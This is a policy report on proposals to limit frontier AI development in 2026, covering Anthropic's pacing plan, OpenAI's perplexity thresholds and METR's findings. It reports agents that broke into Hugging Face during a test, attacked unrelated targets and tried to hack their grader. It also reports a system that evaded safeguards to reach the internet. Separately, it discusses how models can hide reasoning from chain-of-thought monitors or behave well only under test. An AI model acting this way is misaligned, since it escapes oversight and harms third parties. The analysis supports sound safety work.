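# Limits on Advanced AI Development: Whether to Set Them Now, on What Principles, and How to Keep the Benefits

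## What a limit on AI development is, and why the question is pressing

A limit on AI development is any rule or commitment that restricts how companies and laboratories build artificial intelligence. On 30 November 2026, the heads of two leading American AI companies asked for such limits while also praising what AI will bring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that he moved from biology to AI because he thought it would become the best way to find treatments faster. He still expects great gains in medicine, science and poverty reduction, but his essay also outlines a law to slow the technology down. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in a post that also proposed limits on how capable the most advanced systems may become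 relative to people. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) likened the scene to a story from a satirical newspaper, since Altman runs one of the companies that set the pace.

Altman, Brockman and Amodei see no contradiction. Altman and Brockman derive both halves from one belief, that AI should give people more power and leave them in control of the future. Amodei reasons from the size of the risk. He argues that the chance of disaster isn't fixed and depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, developing AI more slowly could keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the danger. But delay also does harm, because some people would die waiting for a cure that arrives two years late. A limit also binds only the developers who accept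 it.

People who accept that there is a danger still disagree about the remedy. OpenAI's leaders would restrict how capable systems become until safeguards catch up, while Amodei would mainly restrict how fast they improve. Others would ban some systems outright, and still others think any such limit is premature.

### The vocabulary

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training sets these weights. A computer runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the output. In the first and longest stage of training a language model, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used across all stages. A frontier model is a general-purpose model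 at or near the highest capability yet reached.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that the next piece of text is, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a choice among ten equally likely candidates.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Monitorability is how well people, or other systems, can tell what a model is doing and why. The two are separate, because a model might behave well while nobody can tell whether it will continue to. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work.

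Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in two senses. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for a system that designs and builds its successor with no human involved. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay before his November one, used it for AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was already starting across the industry. In this report, it means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, and it is "full" only when no human takes part. Amodei's claim that the process has begun is therefore consistent with his claim, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, that models cannot yet build their successors on their own.

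### What a limit can restrict, and at what stage

Some limits restrict use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company offers the model to the general public with safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Other limits restrict behaviour. Scientists who met in Beijing in 2024, for example, wanted no AI system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A red line is an outright ban on a use, a behaviour, or the building of a whole kind of system.

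A capability limit restricts what a system could do, whether or not anyone has asked it to. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one on 22 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he wants companies to agree on thresholds, defined partly by perplexity, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. This limit is conditional, because companies could cross the thresholds once they show that the safeguards work. A speed limit restricts how fast capabilities grow without setting a final level. Anthropic adopted one on 30 November by committing to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using that model to improve future ones. Such rules are part of a wider policy called pacing, which slows the growth of the most advanced systems' capabilities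 so that safety work can keep up.

The stage at which a limit applies matters as much as what it limits, and Anthropic applied limits at three stages in 2026: training, internal use and public release. It postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. The Straits Times reports that it also delayed the full deployment of a frontier model among its own staff. For public release, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

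Rules about public release were long the most familiar kind of limit, since customers and criminals first get access to a model when it is released. These rules don't cover a model that causes harm inside the company during training or testing, or one that speeds up research for months before any outsider sees it. Amodei's proposed law would therefore apply earlier. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it would require companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and let regulators block either step.

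### From the 2023 letter to the proposals of November 2026

The first prominent demand for a limit came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No such pause followed. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of models that can. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from the models of 2026.

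In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists issued the Beijing statement, which named several red lines besides self-copying, including helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Conditional limits have therefore existed on paper for more than two years, although each company was to set its own. In September 2025 a public appeal called for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and in October another called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

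In 2026, people inside AI companies began calling for limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists among the forerunners of OpenAI's proposal a July appeal by 1,134 employees of AI companies and Altman's September request to the UN Security Council for shared standards on frontier AI. In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei called for coordination among companies and between governments, and for embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's). The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a slowdown, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed with it. Pachocki's thresholds and the two texts of 30 November followed.

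American law has hardly changed in that time. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal legislation as largely stalled under a Republican Congress that follows Trump's lead. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have joined the calls for a bill, though the White House may respond coolly.

### What changed in 2026

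Amodei said two developments had persuaded him that investing in safety was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly. One was the speed of progress since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing ability to build AI. The other was an incident at OpenAI in July.

The incident involved agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their cyberattack skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, without being asked to. On 26 August METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in the case. Amodei, who cites that investigation, describes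 the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed, and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance.

The damage was small, but Amodei was alarmed that the agents had coordinated and were indifferent to their assigned task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That figure is one man's forecast, and he runs OpenAI's chief competitor, though he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Even without the forecast, the incident shows that a swarm of agents did something harmful that their developer neither requested nor prevented. It happened during a test, so a rule about public release would not have applied. In September another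 OpenAI system got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

The best outside evidence on the speed of progress also comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks from August to October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the central estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index, which combines many test results into one score, rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute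 did not explain the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

The share of research that AI does is harder to measure. Anthropic's staff told METR that they used models mainly as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions were still secondary, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and the much smaller, twofold gain for the company as a whole supports that judgment. People answer such polls quickly, and a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

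Results outside the companies' own research point to the same rise in capability. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge produced a reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the machine-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At the end of November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had helped to find a new algorithm relevant to lattice-based cryptography, which underlies two major encryption standards. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by 3 December the US government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

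### The case that progress is less explosive

None of this establishes a runaway process. At double the pace, four years of progress at the old rate would take two. For progress to run away, the pace would have to keep rising as each generation of models sped up work on the next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

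The multiple also depends on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The index consists largely of tasks with easily checked answers, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the multiple.

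Anthropic's own assessment was more cautious than METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company acknowledged in its public August report that AI had sped up its work markedly, but held that the pace had not yet doubled. In its system card of 1 September, Anthropic rated its newest model well below its human researchers and described the acceleration as in line with existing trends. Its assessment is closer to METR's result than it seems. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is also less than double. The margin is small, though. Anthropic conceded in the confidential version of the August report that the true figure might exceed two, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

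When models are this close to a threshold, much depends on who judges whether they have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In November Anthropic still did not declare that its latest model had crossed the threshold, a judgement that Mowshowitz disputes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Outsiders can hardly settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*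 (2026) reproduces. He said that the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

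## Limits that rise as safeguards are shown to work

A conditional limit is attractive mainly because developers earn permission to go further by addressing the problem people are worried about. A waiting period ends on a set date whether or not researchers have learned anything, and a permanent ban gives up any benefits the banned system could have brought. Under a conditional limit, people can keep using models below the threshold, and companies can keep competing to make them cheaper and more useful. Safety research also gains commercial value, because companies need it to get permission to build the next model.

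The 30 November proposal by OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, has two principles. The first is to set limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows, and as people themselves become more capable. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman want every developer to share these standards, since a company that holds back alone falls behind those that don't. They write that their own pause in September came at "a real competitive cost".

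### Why alignment might not be enough

Altman and Brockman argue that even a system perfectly aligned with its users might need limits on how capable it becomes, because something "vastly beyond our understanding" might also be beyond human control. They make this argument in a single sentence, without explaining the steps.

Suppose a perfectly aligned system proposes a plan for a country's power grid, and no engineer can follow its reasoning. People can still accept or refuse the plan, but they can't tell whether it is good, so they accept it because earlier plans worked. After some years, nobody can run the grid without the system or predict what would happen if they refused a plan. People still have a formal right to decide, but they can no longer use it, even though the system was aligned throughout.

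Perfect alignment is also hard to verify, because a system with the right aims and one that merely behaves well in tests look alike to an observer who can't follow how either reaches its decisions. Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA* reports that Pachocki distinguishes between carrying out instructions correctly and keeping to humane principles in situations that are new, ambiguous or hostile. He thinks current methods can produce good behaviour in familiar conditions but don't guarantee it in unfamiliar ones. His reason, quoted in The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*, is that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step using an enormous amount of compute, and they can't assume that the result generalises from human principles as a person would.

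Huxiu's hostile commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) objects that this confuses explanation with control, since people choose the training data, the objective and the optimisation method, and can switch the training off. This is a fair point. Doctors, for example, have long used drugs whose mechanism nobody understood, because trials showed what the drugs did. But a model, unlike a drug, may behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI also had all the controls the commentary lists, yet its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

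A perfectly aligned system might explain itself, or hold back, if people wanted to stay in charge, but people would still have to judge whether its explanation was true. The original argument is convincing for a system as far beyond its overseers as Altman and Brockman imagine. It gives little help in deciding how far is too far, which requires some way of measuring capability.

### What perplexity measures

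OpenAI's leaders favour perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and describe it as their "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To score the model, a developer takes text that was not in the training data and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss, L, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities over n tokens, and perplexity follows from it:

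L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity = exp(L)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Pachocki's term "log-perplexity" is another name for L. The typical probability the model gives a correct token is exp(−L). Lambert's *Perplexity of a probability distribution* explains that this is a geometric average, which very low probabilities pull down sharply. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 0.9 and the next 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the geometric average is only 0.3.

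OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki published on 22 November, gives the company's scores from GPT-3.5 onward. The test text is computer code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of the company's code. The table shows his log-perplexity figures and two numerical columns calculated from them.

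| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model later used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | "Groundbreaking" mathematical results |
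| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

These conversions assume natural logarithms, which ZeroEntropy's *Perplexity* notes are the usual choice for cross-entropy loss. If OpenAI used base two, the typical probability would be 50 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 59 per cent for the mathematics model.

The rise from 37 to 47 per cent between an early chatbot and a system that settles open questions in mathematics compounds with each token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a model whose loss is lower by 0.23 per token gives the correct passage a probability about ten billion times higher. A small difference in the score can therefore reflect a large difference in how much of the text's structure a model has captured.

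### From a score to a limit

Pachocki calls a pre-trained model a compressor, because text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. He argues that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, draw out abilities already latent in the pre-trained model. On this view, surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so the prediction score is the measure to watch.

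He also holds that nobody can predict from the score which abilities a model will have. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and each later step brought another ability that had not been obvious beforehand. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a stronger version of the point from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who said that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

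Pachocki thinks the matter is urgent because research on pre-training could soon see the kind of rapid progress that AI has made in mathematics. OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and after it moved to a model at about 0.76, the answers began to arrive one after another. Pre-training research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but its researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. Pachocki writes that AI could produce many such ideas in quick succession as soon as 2027, and that each would make the next model a better researcher. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up if AI research accelerates as much as it might.

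So he asks developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the new range by the time anyone first uses them, which includes attacking one another's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) to find the flaws. He also asks them to commit to the conditional limit, which would be based on perplexity and other measurements and would be the first of a series.

The forecast for 2027 is the weakest part. It extrapolates from one field to another, and mathematics may be a favorable example because a proof can be confirmed without a training run. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its scores during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. Mowshowitz also doubts that the lower score caused the mathematical breakthrough, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. His doubt matters more for where to set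 a threshold than for whether to have one, because if unforeseen abilities keep appearing, developers have reason to get their safeguards ready beforehand, whatever the cause.

### Why monitorability comes first

Altman and Brockman want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. The difficulty is with chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before it answers, and a monitor, often another model, reads them for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to cheat.

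In "An Alien Mind", an essay of 6 September, Pachocki conceded that this method's reliability was "progressively diminishing", as quoted in The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026). Models' written reasoning is increasingly mixed with conversation and tool use. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns Of AI Risks, Calls For Slower Development* adds that more advanced systems could learn to take the checks into account and alter what they reveal. Huxiu reports that stronger pre-training also contributes, because it lets a model work through a problem well without writing down the steps.

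Better pre-training, the last of these causes, lowers perplexity and also leaves less for a monitor to read. The perplexity score that would trigger the limit therefore tracks, at least roughly, the decline of the monitoring that developers now rely on, which is the best reason to pair the score with this safeguard. In practice, monitorability also comes before other safeguards, because a developer who can't tell what a model is doing can't show that its alignment training worked.

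Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating or training them, so ordinary tests won't fill the gap. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would still pass. By September, outside observers saw the problem in an actual model. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the lack of monitorability in OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra alarming.

Pachocki gives "a successor to CoT monitors" (chain-of-thought monitors) as an example of the milestone but doesn't describe it. The present method's failures suggest that a successor would have to detect reasoning that never appears in writing, which probably means interpreting the numbers a model computes between input and output. It would also have to track communication among many agents, since the July attack depended on their coordination. And it would have to keep working after developers have used it,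 because a company that retrains a model whenever the monitor flags it may end up with a model whose misbehavior the monitor can't detect.

Developers would also need evidence that the new monitor worked. They could train a hidden aim into a model, give the model to a team that didn't know what the aim was, and count how often the monitor found the aim and how often it raised a false alarm. A planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so even a good result would leave some doubt. The bigger problem is that the evidence has to come from models below the threshold, while the safeguard has to work on models above it. Setting thresholds closer together would narrow this gap but couldn't eliminate it.

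A Huxiu commentary argues that Pachocki's programme is circular, because he proposes to make progress on alignment by building an automated AI researcher, and so would use a system he doesn't understand to work out how to understand it. The commentary allows that scientists have used poorly understood tools before. A threshold partly answers the objection, because the automated researcher could be a model from below the limit, where monitoring is more reliable. The strength of this answer depends on how reliable monitoring still is, and Pachocki himself says its reliability is already declining, which is not very reassuring.

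Developers may be able to slow the decline. According to Diario TI, a technical paper that Pachocki co-wrote calls chain-of-thought monitoring promising but potentially fragile, and urges developers to study how their training decisions affect it. A limit that depended on monitorability would give companies a reason to prefer designs that people can still inspect, even when less readable ones would perform better.

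### What the score leaves out

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in perplexity as a shared measure. One is that laboratories train and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also make scores harder to compare. Suppose one tokenizer treats "monitors" as a single token, and a model gives it a probability of one in 16. Another tokenizer splits the word in two, and a second model gives each half a probability of one in four. Both models gave the whole word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 16 on it and the second a perplexity of 4. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, which compares models after correcting for this effect, found that the correction changed scores by between zero and more than 20 per cent.

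Models with different tokenizers can be compared in bits per byte. As leon2k2k2k explains in *Parameter Golf*, this measure is the total base-two logarithmic loss over a text divided by the text's length in bytes. In the example, both models have a loss of 4 bits over 8 letters, or 0.5 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested the same unit when he published a score of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base. That was close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores were directly comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set and the companies share a tokenizer. This shows that companies can compare their models, though Suleyman acknowledged that the conditions were unusually favourable.

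OpenAI's own curve may have the same problem. Mowshowitz notes that the company moved to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to cut text into fewer pieces, so an uncorrected curve would probably understate the progress made at that point. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out, because the set of held-out text is small.

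Perplexity's most important weakness as a basis for a limit is that it doesn't measure gains from reasoning. A chain of thought makes a model far more capable without changing its score. Mowshowitz reads the published scores as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and attributes OpenAI's progress in that time almost entirely to later training and the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise finds that the faster growth in its general index of capability roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score would have done little to restrain this progress. Pachocki could reply that reasoning became productive only because GPT-4's pre-training was good enough to support it. That may be true, but it would make perplexity a measure of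 a model's potential, when the effects on people depend on the capabilities developers draw out of it.

The score also doesn't correspond to any particular task, so two models with equal scores could differ greatly in what they can do to a computer network. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a theoretical paper, proves a related result about compact versions of the standard design for language models. If such a model predicts one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another that it gets wrong despite giving it a very low perplexity. The theorem doesn't show that such sequences are common, so it casts less doubt on an average over a large test set than on any single reading.

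The last weakness is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. Text is never completely predictable, since a programmer could reasonably write the next line in several ways. Some of the loss therefore comes from the data and can't be reduced, and only the remainder reflects the model's shortcomings. If the floor is 0.60, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.68 halves the remainder, from 0.16 to 0.08. If it is 0.40, the same fall cuts the remainder by less than a quarter. Pachocki expects that near the floor the score will seem to improve more slowly while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. Evenly spaced thresholds would then allow ever larger leaps between them.

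Turning the score into a limit would also give a company close to that limit a reason to make its model look worse, when companies usually want to look good on a test. The company could choose a tokenizer that splits text into fewer pieces, or test on data unlike the data it trained on. It could also leave pre-training alone and spend its money on reasoning, which the score doesn't measure. A fixed public method would deal with the first two tactics, but only a second measurement would deal with the third.

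Perplexity also doesn't fit the first of Altman and Brockman's principles, which calls for a limit relative to people. Perplexity is a property of a model and a body of text, and no score on OpenAI's code marks the point at which a model has gone too far beyond human understanding.

### Compute, dangerous tasks and autonomy

Training compute is the easiest alternative to measure. An official can estimate it before a run begins from how many chips will run and for how long, and it includes the later stages of training that perplexity leaves out. But the same compute yields a better model every year as methods improve. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better guide for pacing because a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

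Developers can forecast a model's perplexity before training it. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a team that published a predicted loss of 2.252 before starting a run of 10²³ operations. (The figure can't be compared with OpenAI's, which come from different text.) A regulator could therefore apply a perplexity limit before training starts. However, the run's final loss was lower than forecast, and an error in that direction could let a model breach the limit, so any such rule would need a margin.

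Tests of dangerous tasks come closest to measuring what people fear. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is dangerous whatever its perplexity. Developers can also use such tests to learn which safeguards they need. But someone must think of a danger before anyone can test for it, and Pachocki's worry is about abilities that nobody is testing for. Tests also go out of date. He notes that the benchmarks of GPT-3's day were largely useless by GPT-4 because models had reached the top scores. For AI research ability, METR (2026) finds that few good benchmarks exist, that most lack a human baseline or have one only at 8 or 40 hours of work, and that the problems often don't resemble frontier research. An agent might do well on textbook problems but fail to improve algorithms that experts have already refined.

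A limit could instead apply to autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person's approval. This addresses the fear of losing control better than a limit based on any score, and a company can enforce it through the permissions it gives its agents. However, autonomy depends on how people use a model as much as on the model itself. The same model can serve as an assistant or as an unsupervised agent, and a person who approves every step without reading it still technically complies with the rule. Pachocki also objects that the usual concern with how far AI has replaced human researchers overlooks the main danger, a sudden improvement in pre-training methods. That could happen while people were still nominally in charge of the work. Perplexity would reflect the improvement regardless of how much of the work AI had done.

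These measures fail in different ways, so there is reason to use several. Perplexity or compute could determine when a model needs close examination, and the tests of dangerous tasks could determine which safeguards it then needs. Altman and Brockman allow for this when they propose perplexity "alongside other evaluations". Perplexity is useful as a warning of dangers that no one has yet listed, but it can't be the test for clearing a model as safe.

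### From company policies to a common threshold

OpenAI's leaders have held a version of this view since at least May 2023, when Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reported on a note by Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever. They wanted an international body that could inspect systems, demand audits and restrict deployment, and they suggested the leading companies might collectively agree to limit the growth of capability. They thought stopping altogether would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

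The leading companies then wrote rules for themselves of the form "if a model can do this, we must have that safeguard". Diario TI summarises two of these policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, and sets the evaluations and safeguards required at different levels of capability before deployment or further development. Anthropic's policy includes evaluations, risk reports and protection requirements for progressively more capable models. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* gives an example of such rules in practice. After OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra found a significant increase in cyber capabilities, the company strengthened its safeguards and added monitoring of the model's behaviour.

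The November proposals keep this structure but change how the thresholds are set. Under existing policies, each company writes its own thresholds for the dangers it has identified, then judges whether it has crossed them. The dispute between METR and Anthropic over automated research shows how hard it is for outsiders to check that judgement. A common perplexity threshold would replace it with a measurement that applies to all developers and covers dangers no one has identified yet. Deciding whether a company's safeguards are sufficient would still take judgement, and Altman and Brockman accept that the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

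### The missing number, milestone and verifier

Neither text states where the first limit would be. The Straits Times pointed out that Pachocki had named no initial level or date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports Reuters' observation that the plan doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman could have filled these gaps eight days later, but Constantin found that they didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

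So far as OpenAI has answered these questions, it says they should be settled by agreement. Pachocki asked for an industry standard that would contain both the limit and the conditions for going beyond it, and presented publishing his scores as a first step. Altman has pointed to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of 29 September, as a possible forum for the talks. In a post quoted in Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, he noted that the laboratories had already agreed under the accord to establish safety standards, and thought that discussing perplexity could further that aim. He and Brockman also say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

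This argument has some merit. A number that OpenAI chose alone, on a test made of its own code, would look like an attempt to fix the rules in its favour. Others would also find it hard to accept before they had scores to compare, and so far only Microsoft has published one. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capability, and that securities law may make it risky for the company to release such figures before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market flotation ends.

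The answer works less well for the milestone, because OpenAI doesn't need its rivals' consent to describe what a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring should detect, or what error rate it would accept. It could publish a draft for others to criticise. Until someone publishes one, a developer that wants to proceed can declare almost any improvement in monitoring sufficient.

Pachocki's figures suggest a first limit at about 0.70, although he doesn't propose one. He expects unknown abilities from 0.70 downwards, and he wants norms for testing such models in place by the time anyone first uses them. A limit restrains only developers who haven't yet crossed it, so it would need to be set before they do. OpenAI already has a model at about 0.76, and Mowshowitz reads its chart as showing a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an internal model that comes next.

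## Limits on the speed of development

Setting a capability threshold requires a number, and nobody has agreed on one. Supporters of a speed limit can justify it without knowing which level of capability is dangerous, as long as they are right that capability is growing faster than anyone's ability to make it safe.

Suppose a company builds a new frontier model every four months but needs a year to learn how to monitor each one properly. It falls further behind with every model. More money helps only up to a point, because some of the work, such as waiting for a flaw to show up in use, can't be hurried. The company also can't do all the work in advance, because some flaws will be in models that don't exist yet. If it built one model a year, the same staff could keep up, and what they learned from each model would help them with the next. Customers would keep the models they had and get better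 ones later.

Amodei argued along these lines in September. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He doesn't propose halting training, and he expects progress to seem fast even after companies slow down. His argument depends on companies using the extra time for alignment, because a company that merely slowed down would reach the same danger a little later.

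### From three steps to five principles

The September essay proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators so that outsiders could verify its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver, since competition law may forbid rivals to agree on how fast they develop products. It also reports that he described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

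The same article raises the question of how to measure the speed of development. Amodei based his idea of a speed limit on SALT, the American and Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. There is also no agreed unit for the rate of self-improvement.

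The November essay turned the plan into an outline for American law, which would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
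2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside bodies that the government licenses, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside assessors access close to an employee's, much as banks admit supervisors.
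4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

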